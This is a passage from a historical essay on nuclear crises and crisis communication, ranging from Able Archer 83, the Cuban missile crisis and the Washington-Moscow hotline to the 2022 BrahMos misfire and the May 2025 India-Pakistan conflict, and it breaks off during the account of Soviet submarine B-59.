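The search for signs of an attack began in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war. He gave a special institute until November to write the instructions for collecting evidence, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers later blamed the haste for badly thought-out questions. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent a new directive to its stations in London and other NATO capitals. Headquarters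 estimated that a strike would come seven to ten days after a preliminary NATO decision to attack. It also ordered the stations to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new, which the KGB had never required before.

Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), describes the signs that officers were to look for, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, large blood drives, museums packing away their collections, money moving to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

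Most of these signs also appear in peacetime, so the estimated risk of an attack depends heavily on how analysts combine them. Suppose an analyst judges each of ten signs to be twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If he treats them as independent and multiplies the ratios, the odds of an attack rise 1,024-fold. But if one innocent event, such as a military exercise, explains all ten, they amount to a single sign and the odds should only about double. In autumn 1983, Soviet and East German officials were still arguing about how to weigh the signs.

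According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYAN in the KGB's London station thought an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters. In March 1984 the station cabled Moscow a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise, describing it as "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised another report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting. The reports usually left out their sources and any context, so a reader in Moscow could mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence from an agent. The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded reports and the reports worried them further.

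Most of this evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and defected in 1985. The best examples date from four months after the November 1983 exercise at the centre of the war scare, so they are better evidence of how the programme worked than of what anyone in Moscow believed during the exercise.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was NATO's annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of a much larger series of exercises called Autumn Forge. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons, then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe, and finally with an all-out attack.

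The Soviet Union also expected the first American Pershing II missiles to arrive in West Germany within weeks. The Board noted that these missiles had a range of about 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. But Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, and the Soviets calculated that they would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes.

Several features of the exercise were new. NATO tested different procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on messages from headquarters to the units below. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started on general alert, but this time messages sent before the exercise moved them up through each stage of alert, as would happen before a war. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and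 For Real*, add that Autumn Forge had included 170 radio-silent flights that brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Staff had also referred to B-52 flights as nuclear "strikes" in several slips of the tongue.

Reagan, his vice president, the Joint Chiefs and NATO's supreme commander stayed out of Able Archer 83. According to Miles, the White House arranged their absence to make clear that the exercise was only a rehearsal. But Soviet planners had particular reason to suspect exercises, because the Soviet Union had used manoeuvres as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Warsaw Pact's own war games also always had NATO turning a large training exercise into an attack.

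The Soviet response was much larger than in previous years. According to the Board, preparations began on 20 October. From 4 to 10 November air force units suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, and some forces went to 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions over northern seas. On 8 or 9 November, KGB headquarters told its stations in Western Europe to report on a raised alert at American bases. Declassified signals intelligence published by the National Security Archive in 2021 indicated that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". But American intelligence did not detect the large-scale mobilisation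 it expected before an attack on NATO.

Leonard Perroots, later a lieutenant general, was the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Forces in Europe, at Ramstein in West Germany. In *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), he recalled that his analysts thought one Soviet squadron was loading a combination of weapons it had never loaded before, which suggested that it was arming for war. Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the alert of their real forces. Perroots said they should watch carefully, but the evidence did not justify raising the alert.

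Minter's bases were already practising an alert. If he had agreed to a real one, Soviet observers would have seen bombs and crews moving at the bases the KGB had just asked about, and might well have concluded that the exercise was a cover. Perroots knew nothing of the KGB's orders, and the full extent of the Soviet alert became clear only two weeks after the exercise ended. "If I had known then what I later found out," he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given." The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". CIA officials who answered his memo noted his complaint that agencies in Washington had relevant information that his command lacked. They admitted intelligence failures and accepted that an American alert might have had "serious escalatory consequences", according to the National Security Archive. The State Department printed the memo in its official history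 in 2021 but later removed 15 pages about Able Archer without explanation, the Archive reported.

### The dispute over the war scare

Some parts of the case that Able Archer nearly started a war are much better supported than others. The best supported is that Soviet leaders had become more afraid of an American attack. The Board pointed to expensive measures that began well before the exercise. In 1981 the Soviet navy ordered submarines waiting in port for their next patrol to be ready to fire within three or four hours. In January 1983 the armed forces created a new alert condition for a surprise attack already under way. William Casey, the director of the CIA, argued to Reagan in June 1984 that measures which used up resources and annoyed consumers and soldiers were harder to dismiss as propaganda than speeches. Reagan called the events "really scary". The CIA's historian Benjamin Fischer,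 in *A Cold War Conundrum* (CIA, 1997), also judged that the fears were closer to genuine than staged.

But a state may take expensive precautions against a danger it considers distant. According to Miles, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. In June 1983, when he was the Soviet leader, he warned an American visitor that war might come through miscalculation. He seems to have worried about growing Soviet weakness and accidents, and may not have expected a deliberate attack at any particular moment.

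RYAN is a much weaker part of the case. Miles found that it was still largely a research project in November 1983, though some popular accounts say it raised the alarm that month. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told his East German allies that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken" about it. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought it a "burdensome waste of time". Even Gordievsky later agreed that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take RYAN seriously.

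This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of a model that had been sending the Politburo scores since 1979. The two accounts may partly describe different things, one a working model of the balance of power and the other an unfinished system for processing signs of an attack. Miles's evidence strongly suggests that Soviet leaders did not receive a computer warning of an attack, but it does not rule out that ordinary written reports reached them and made them more suspicious.

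Nobody seriously disputes that some Soviet forces raised their readiness, but there is disagreement about why. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", and thought that some units were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. Jones and his co-authors find the Board's judgement especially persuasive because it could see all the relevant American intelligence. The Board added, however, that the depth of the concern was "difficult to gauge". Its sources were good at showing where aircraft and weapons went, but it inferred the motives itself and interviewed no Soviet officials.

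Miles thinks the Soviet forces were answering a large exercise with a display of their own readiness, as both alliances often did. Some missile crews also went on higher alert, but their officers told them the reason was the national holiday on 7 November. Miles also argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the NATO script reached nuclear use, which would have been an odd moment to relax if commanders feared a disguised attack. This would be a very good argument if the date were certain, but the Board put the end of the flight suspension at 10 November and found that Soviet forces were back to normal on the 11th. The dates of the exercise have also caused confusion. In *War Scare* (Unredacted, 2017), an exchange of letters, Jones used a US Air Force report to correct the historian Gordon Barrass, who had dated the exercise from 2 November.

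Miles's East European documents fill a large gap but have limits. An East German military overview described the nuclear strikes in the NATO script as "a function of the exercise's objectives" that did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. That overview was written before the exercise and its title refers to a related one, so it is evidence of what East German officers expected, not of how anyone reacted in November. A Czechoslovak report from 1984 gave Able Archer barely a page, but it was written after the exercise had passed without incident. The better evidence from the time is that Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers also listened to the test signals on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order to release weapons.

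Almost no evidence supports the most dramatic claim, that Soviet leaders considered striking first. The Politburo discussed domestic business on 15 November, at its first meeting after the exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the matter never came before the Politburo. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said he had not heard of the exercise at the time. Andropov was seriously ill and away from the Kremlin, but his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. Miles adds that in September the General Staff had immediately accepted Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false, which officers expecting an attack would probably not have done.

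These witnesses often spoke decades later, and former officials have reasons to deny that they panicked. The KGB archives are closed, and the Board noted that only a few Politburo members took part in security discussions, so the lack of any mention in the minutes does not settle the matter. But Gordievsky, the main witness for the opposing view, was in London and could not have seen the leadership's discussions. Researchers have not found the telegram of 8 or 9 November that he described. In a later interview he called the exercise a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

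Most likely, some Soviet air units prepared for nuclear war while the top leaders neither expected an attack nor discussed launching one. This is less frightening than the popular story, but local commanders can still respond to each other's alerts before any leader has decided anything, a danger that Perroots happened to avoid.

American officials were too quick to dismiss Soviet fears of an attack. In 1984 two intelligence estimates stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and dismissed the talk of war as propaganda. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American strike, since he knew how preposterous the idea was. This assumption, that an adversary can see one's own peaceful intentions, drives Jervis's spiral. The estimates may well have been right about the top leaders,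 but the Board complained that the analysts knew too little about Soviet decision-making to be so sure. It wanted them to estimate both the probability of each explanation and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Under that approach, even a fairly small chance that the fear was real would have been a good reason to run exercises more carefully.

### The American alert of October 1973

In 1973 the United States raised its nuclear alert to send Moscow a message, which NATO had not meant to do with its 1983 exercise. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army, despite a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had arranged. Egypt asked both governments to send forces to uphold the ceasefire. That evening Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Richard Nixon proposing that they do so together, and said the Soviet Union would have to consider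 acting alone if the United States would not join in.

American officials already knew that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. They had also noticed that Soviet transport aircraft had stopped flying supplies to the Middle East, which might mean Moscow needed the planes for troops. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met the secretary of defense and other senior officials late that night, without Nixon. Shortly before midnight they ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. They also alerted an airborne division and recalled B-52 bombers from Guam. They wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the activity quickly and Soviet leaders to conclude that sending troops to Egypt would be too dangerous, but they did not intend to start a nuclear war.

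Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who helped prepare papers for the Politburo during the war, described its reaction to the alert in *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* (1995). The leaders were surprised and angry. They had not decided to send troops, and Brezhnev had meant his warning to press Washington into restraining Israel. They did not at first see what the alert had to do with his letter, and some suspected that Nixon was trying to distract attention from the Watergate scandal. Several members wanted to answer with military measures. Brezhnev preferred not to respond at all, and the Politburo agreed.

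Kissinger regarded the alert as a success, because no Soviet troops went to Egypt and Moscow accepted a United Nations force without soldiers from either superpower. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), argued that the Soviet leaders were not planning to intervene, so the alert prevented nothing and risked provoking them. Israelyan's account supports them, although he published it more than twenty years after the crisis. Kissinger could not have known what the Politburo had decided, and the airborne divisions gave him good reason to worry. But his signal depended on Soviet leaders connecting the alert with Brezhnev's letter, and at first they did not. The crisis eased partly because Egypt dropped its request for American and Soviet troops the next day, and partly because Brezhnev chose not to respond to an alert he did not understand.

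## Failed messages between governments

In 1973 the American alert reached Soviet leaders quickly, but they could not tell what Washington meant by it. Governments in a crisis also send letters, make telephone calls and use go-betweens. To calm a crisis, such a message must meet five conditions:

- it must arrive;
- it must arrive in time for the recipient to act on it;
- it must be authentic, meaning that it comes from someone with authority to speak for the other government;
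- the recipient must understand it;
- the recipient must believe it.

Better equipment helps mostly with the first three. It does less to make a message believed, because a government that is about to attack also has reason to send reassuring messages. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 50%, and their rival then tells them it is not planning one. If an aggressor would be just as likely as a peaceful rival to say this, the estimate should stay at 50%. If a peaceful rival would say it 90% of the time and an aggressor only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall to 25%. Reassurance is therefore most informative when it includes a step that an aggressor would be much less willing to take, such as visibly withdrawing bombers.

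### Khrushchev's letters of October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island and demanded that Khrushchev remove them. The two leaders had no direct link. The time stamps on Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) and on Kennedy's replies, together with other records of the crisis, give this sequence in Washington time:

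- 26 October, 9:43 a.m.: a messenger takes a private letter from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow, where staff translate it and cable it to Washington in sections.
- 26 October, 9:15 p.m.: the White House receives the text, eleven and a half hours later.
- 27 October, about 10 a.m.: Kennedy is meeting his advisers when news agencies report a different message from Khrushchev, which has gone out on Radio Moscow.
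- 27 October, about 7:45 p.m.: Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, meets Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador.
- 27 October, 8:05 p.m.: the State Department cables the president's reply to Moscow, having already given the text to the Soviet embassy and the press.
- 28 October, about 9 a.m.: Radio Moscow broadcasts Khrushchev's agreement to remove the missiles.

The letter of 26 October was long and emotional. Khrushchev asked only for a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba, and suggested that Soviet military specialists would then no longer need to be there. He did not plainly offer to withdraw the missiles. In the broadcast of 27 October he did offer to withdraw them, but only if the United States removed its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers at first thought the news agencies had garbled the private letter. When they realised this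 was a new message, some suspected that hardliners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev.

The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in the Soviet archives, found a simpler explanation. Khrushchev wrote the first letter when he thought an American invasion might be very close. When no attack had come by the 27th, he decided he could ask for more. He sent the new demand by radio because it was faster than the embassy. But the whole world heard it, and Kennedy could not accept it without appearing to trade away the defence of an ally.

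On 26 October, Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington, had lunch with John Scali, a television reporter. Scali came away with what seemed to be a Soviet offer to remove the missiles, under United Nations inspection, in exchange for a promise not to invade. American officials mistakenly thought the offer came from Khrushchev and used it to interpret the vaguer letter that arrived that evening. Feklisov had no authority to make an offer, and each man later said the other had proposed it.

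Kennedy answered the private letter in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962). He welcomed Khrushchev's wish for a prompt solution and insisted that work on the Cuban bases stop first. His only reference to the broadcast was a vague mention of later talks on "other armaments".

Robert Kennedy discussed the missiles in Turkey privately with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, whose reports went straight to Moscow. He had previously used a Soviet military intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, as a go-between, but Bolshakov had passed on false assurances that there were no offensive missiles in Cuba. According to Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy told him that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles from Turkey within four or five months but could say nothing about it in public, and asked for an answer by the next day. In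 his own memo, Robert Kennedy wrote that he had ruled out any formal exchange. Two days later, Dobrynin brought him a letter from Khrushchev that put the bargain in writing, and Robert Kennedy returned it.

Khrushchev was already inclined to retreat by the time his colleagues discussed Dobrynin's report, so the private offer probably made the decision easier rather than causing it. The official channels were still too slow. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy explained that he was answering the broadcast of 28 October "even though the official text has not yet reached me". Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle.

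### The hotline of 1963

The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. IEEE-USA InSight traces some of the interest in it to *Red Alert*, Peter George's 1958 novel about a nuclear war that starts by mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a link within eight months of the crisis. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) limited its use to a "time of emergency" and made each side responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own head of government. American negotiators had in mind a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

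The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried written messages and was never a red telephone. It originally linked teleprinters through a telegraph cable that ran via London and Scandinavia, with a radio circuit as a backup, and both sides encrypted what they sent. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each government could choose its own words and leave the translation to the recipient's experts. Text also gave leaders a record and some time to consult advisers. On the telephone, an interpreter under pressure might choose the wrong word, or a leader might make a threat in anger. Fax machines later replaced the teleprinters, and computers then replaced the fax machines. The two countries keep any voice links separate from the hotline, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*.

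The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Otherwise Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson's message was easy to believe because Soviet observers could check where the aircraft went.

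### Kosygin's telephone call, March 1969

Less than two years later, Kosygin could not reach China's leaders despite having a direct telephone line to Beijing. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over Zhenbao, an island in the river between their countries, and both governments had nuclear weapons. Hertzfeld (1969), in *Telegram to East German Foreign Ministry from Ambassador to China*, passed on an account by the senior Soviet diplomat in Beijing. On the evening of 21 March, Kosygin tried to telephone Mao Zedong, though he was also willing to talk to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier. The Chinese side would not connect him. Soviet diplomats then tried the foreign ministry, where Chinese officials refused to talk and insulted the Soviet Communist Party.

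Zhou told Richard Nixon three years later that the telephone operator had acted without orders. He said, as the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported from declassified files, that the operator told Kosygin, "You are a revisionist, therefore I will not connect you." The first call may have ended this way, but the Chinese leadership soon adopted the same policy. In *Zhou Enlai's Report to Mao Zedong and Mao's Comments* (1969), dated 22 March, Zhou proposed telling the Soviet government that telephone contact was "no longer proper" and that it should use formal diplomatic channels.

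The line worked and the caller was genuine, but Zhou distrusted the calls. According to the report, this was because Chinese reconnaissance had detected Soviet troops moving near the island, and he thought they might seize it that day. He seems to have regarded the Soviet overture as an "empty gesture", and he sent more troops and weapons to the riverbank.

Mao agreed with Zhou about refusing to talk by telephone, but said officials should immediately prepare for diplomatic negotiations. Zhou and Kosygin met at Beijing airport on 11 September, almost six months later and after another deadly clash in August. The delay may have suited Mao, who did not want to appear to negotiate under threat, but it was dangerous while Soviet officials were hinting at strikes on China's nuclear sites.

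Messages between governments can still fail. A 2008 agreement allows either the United States or China to take 48 hours or more to answer a request for a call on their military hotline, according to a report carried by Setopati, a Nepali news site. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US Navy during a confrontation at sea in March 2009, recalled that when American officials tried the line, "No one answered. It just rang."

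### India's accidental missile launch, March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a fast cruise missile it had developed with Russia, into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged some property. Pakistan's air force had followed it from the start. The next day a Pakistani military spokesman said the missile had taken off near Sirsa in northern India at 6:43 p.m. and seemed to be heading for an Indian firing range. He said it then turned west into Pakistan and came down seven minutes after takeoff. It spent less than four of those minutes in Pakistani airspace.

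Pakistani officers therefore knew the missile's path but not its purpose or payload. What India's leaders knew that evening is less clear, though the crew must have realised almost at once that a missile had launched. India said nothing in public until 11 March, when its defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). That explanation was at best incomplete. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. A later filing to an Indian court, quoted in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (Ul Hassan, 2024), attributed the launch to combat connectors that the crew had left attached while moving loaded missiles by road.

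The two armies have a hotline between their directors general of military operations. CASSTT, a Pakistani think tank, says India did not use it and also broke a 1991 agreement to report accidental airspace violations promptly. CASSTT is not a neutral source, but India has not produced evidence of a call. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, also reported that India had not used the hotline, and that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for retaliation before officers decided that something was wrong. If that report is right, a message within the first few minutes would have been very valuable.

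Pakistan held back in good part because the two countries were at peace, there was only one missile, and it hit nothing important. CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, notes that both governments projected calm afterwards, although Pakistan asked for a joint investigation. India's lawyer later told a court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissal of one of the officers, so he had some reason to stress the danger.

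### The India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure, and for four days the two countries attacked each other with drones, missiles and artillery. This was their most serious military crisis in decades, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

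India avoided military targets in the opening strikes to signal restraint. According to The Free Press Journal, Rajiv Ghai, India's director general of military operations, said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who "brusquely turned down" the approach and warned of a severe response. The message reached Pakistan and was fairly clear, but Pakistan regarded any strike on its territory as an escalation, whatever India's purpose.

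The next exchange was more confused. India reported Pakistani drone and missile attacks on fifteen places during the night of 7 May. In the morning it attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, saying it was responding "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's military denied having launched any drones, so Pakistanis who believed the denial saw the Indian attack as new aggression. The Stimson Center adds that even those who did not believe it might have thought India's reply excessive, because it reached Karachi and Lahore, the country's largest cities.

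In the early hours of 10 May 2025, India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad. The headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which plans for Pakistan's nuclear forces, is in the same military district, more than a kilometre from the base. For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. One former Indian officer told her that the location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Others insisted that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities. Pakistani leaders could have read the strike as an attack on the airbase alone, as a message about India's reach, or as a rehearsal for an attack on their nuclear command.

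The *New York Times* linked Washington's alarm to the Nur Khan strike. The Stimson Center points out that this does not fit CNN's chronology, in which Vice President JD Vance called Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, about "alarming intelligence" several hours before the strike. The strike may have increased the alarm but probably did not start it.

Pakistan then sent an ambiguous signal of its own. At 7:30 a.m. its military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled.

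Fabricated material made it harder to follow events. McClafferty describes deepfakes, AI-made forgeries of video or audio, that showed Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat. Some false claims came from governments and ordinary television channels. That night Pakistan's chief military spokesman alleged that India had fired six missiles that landed in India's own state of Punjab, but there is no evidence of this. Pakistan also claimed to have shot down six Indian jets on 7 May, but the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four.

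### The claim of an autonomous attack on nuclear sites

Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that autonomous weapons "with AI-enabled targeting plans" might attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He adds that India "launched such an attack" in 2025, but gives no evidence.

The claim may refer to Kirana Hills, an area near the Sargodha airbase where many people believe Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Soon after the ceasefire, rumours spread that India had bombed it. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti of the Indian Air Force replied, "We have not hit Kirana Hills." The International Atomic Energy Agency knew of no radiation release from any Pakistani facility, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025), but this does not rule out a strike. The Stimson Center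 found very little evidence of a strike, and at least one of the circulating videos came from another conflict.

India had sent a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target, to find radars near Sargodha. In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, who had been India's most senior officer during the conflict, said that it might have run out of flying time and hit one of the Kirana Hills by accident, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) reported that the weapon was probably an Israeli-designed Harop. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, accepted that India had not intended the strike but said that the hill "was hit very, very accurately", according to Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks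 on Kirana Hills incident* (2026).

Kimball's claim is therefore partly plausible but too strong. A Harop can home in on radar signals by itself, so it is fair to call that mode autonomous, but such homing is decades old and does not require AI. No public evidence shows that AI planned the attack or that India was aiming at a nuclear site. Hitting one by accident would still have been dangerous, because Pakistani officers who found the wreckage could not have known that the weapon had been homing in on a radar.

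### How the ceasefire came about

Around 8 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke by phone to Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief. In that call or one soon afterwards, Rubio seems to have got Pakistan to agree to seek a ceasefire. Pakistan's director general of military operations rang his Indian counterpart, Rajiv Ghai, at 9:15 a.m. Indian time. Ghai did not take the call, officially because he was in meetings, though the Stimson Center thinks the Indian government was probably still deciding what he should say. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, India's foreign minister told Rubio that any proposal must come through the military line. The two officers did not speak until 1:15 p.m., and in another call at about 3:30 p.m. they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m.

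Pakistan thanked Washington for the ceasefire, but India insisted that the two countries had arranged it themselves. Both accounts are partly right. American mediation made Pakistan willing to stop, and the hotline let the two armies settle the terms without India having to accept a mediator. But passing messages through a third party also led to a public dispute when Rubio announced that the two governments would hold talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site" and India quickly denied having agreed to that.

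McClafferty found that the two sides used the hotline throughout the conflict, unlike in some earlier crises, when each feared that the other would use it to deceive. But the officers on the line could not agree to a ceasefire until their political leaders wanted one.

### Whether more communication always helps

Advocates of more communication can cite nearly every case in this section. Faster messages would have spared Kennedy's advisers some dangerous guesswork in 1962, and India could have used a two-minute call in 2022 to explain the missile that Pakistani officers had to interpret on their own. Talking also takes little effort, and it might prevent a war.

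The opposing argument is that leaders often need to retreat without admitting it, and a clear message can make that impossible. Khrushchev's public demand over Turkey made the Cuban missile crisis harder to settle, and a private, deniable promise helped to end it. In 1973 Brezhnev helped to end a crisis by not answering the American alert. In 2025 India and Pakistan each told their own people that they had won. Pakistan also kept quiet about Kirana Hills for more than a year, according to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026). If its officers knew of an impact there, the government avoided having to respond to an attack on a nuclear site by staying silent, though its reasons are unknown.

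These examples suggest that ambiguity can help when it is about who has conceded what, but not when it is about what has just happened. Robert Kennedy was clear with Dobrynin about the missiles in Turkey, and only the public and most of the allies did not know. Pakistan's denial of its drone attacks and India's two days of silence about the BrahMos hid facts that the other side, or its public, needed to judge whether an attack was under way. This kind of ambiguity makes an attack seem more likely without helping anyone back down.

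Even useful ambiguity can make the next crisis worse. McClafferty found no evidence that the rival claims of victory in 2025 were decisive in ending the fighting, and several of her interviewees worried that leaders who claim to have won will feel bound to do at least as much next time. The American promise over Turkey stayed officially secret until the late 1980s, so for a quarter of a century many Americans believed that Kennedy had forced Khrushchev to back down by firmness alone.

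## Forces acting outside their leaders' control

While Kennedy and Khrushchev were exchanging letters in October 1962, their submarines, ships and aircraft kept meeting around Cuba and over the Arctic. Neither leader knew about all of these encounters. On 27 October, three of them became dangerous within about nine hours.

Such incidents reflect the "always/never" conflict in nuclear command and control: weapons must always work when leaders order their use and never be used otherwise. Strict limits on crews help prevent a frightened or misinformed crew from starting a war, but they also let an enemy make the weapons useless by killing the leaders or cutting their communications. Despite this risk, Kennedy ordered electronic locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Automatic retaliation systems are meant to strike back even if the leaders are killed, but an error could set them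 off. The conflict is especially hard to resolve for submarines, which can barely receive messages when they are deep under water.

Many governments have relied on delegated authority, which is permission a leader gives in advance for a subordinate to use force under stated conditions without a further order. In the late 1950s Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority over nuclear weapons, in case an attack cut them off from the president. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes a Soviet example. The captain of the submarine B-75, which carried two nuclear torpedoes, had instructions to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if they were attacked.

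An officer with delegated authority to fire may do so because he wrongly believes that the conditions for using that authority have arisen. He is trying to obey, and the weapon works as designed, but his government never wanted the attack. Such an attack differs from disobedience, in which an officer knowingly breaks orders, and from an accident, in which a weapon goes off or an aircraft strays without anyone intending it.

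### The signals to submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962. The US Navy did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It wanted to find the submarines and make them surface before they could threaten the ships blockading Cuba.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, approved a procedure for signaling Soviet submarines to surface. In *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962), the State Department asked the American embassy to pass the procedure on to the Soviet government. American forces would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", perhaps with a sonar code meaning "rise to surface", and the submarine should surface on an easterly course. The explosives were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades.

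On 24 October Kennedy asked what would happen if a submarine refused to surface, because he did not want the first American attack to be on a Russian submarine. According to a National Security Archive chronology, McNamara answered that holding off could be dangerous too, and that the Navy would move the submarine away by "the pressure of potential destruction". The explosions were therefore supposed to be a harmless signal and also to frighten the crew, two purposes that were hard to combine.

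It is unclear whether the crews knew about the signals. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet commanders said in later interviews that they had never received the message. Peter Huchthausen, an American naval officer who took part in the hunt, wrote that the commanders' headquarters had passed it on by 25 October, but that the men on B-59 still thought at first they were under attack. Either way, a submerged crew had to judge by sound alone. John Peterson, who served on one of the destroyers, later acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different from below.

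At 4:59 p.m. on 27 October the destroyer *Beale* dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59 and got no response. Half an hour later the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades. Inside B-59 the batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the heat and the carbon dioxide. At about 8:50 p.m. the submarine surfaced in the middle of the American ships.

### What Savitsky ordered and what Arkhipov did

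There are two main versions of what the captain, Valentin Savitsky, did. They place the most dangerous moment before and after the submarine surfaced.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, said the incident happened under water. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, an especially heavy explosion infuriates the exhausted Savitsky, who has been unable to reach the General Staff. He says that war may already have started and orders the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then controls his temper, consults Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decides to surface.

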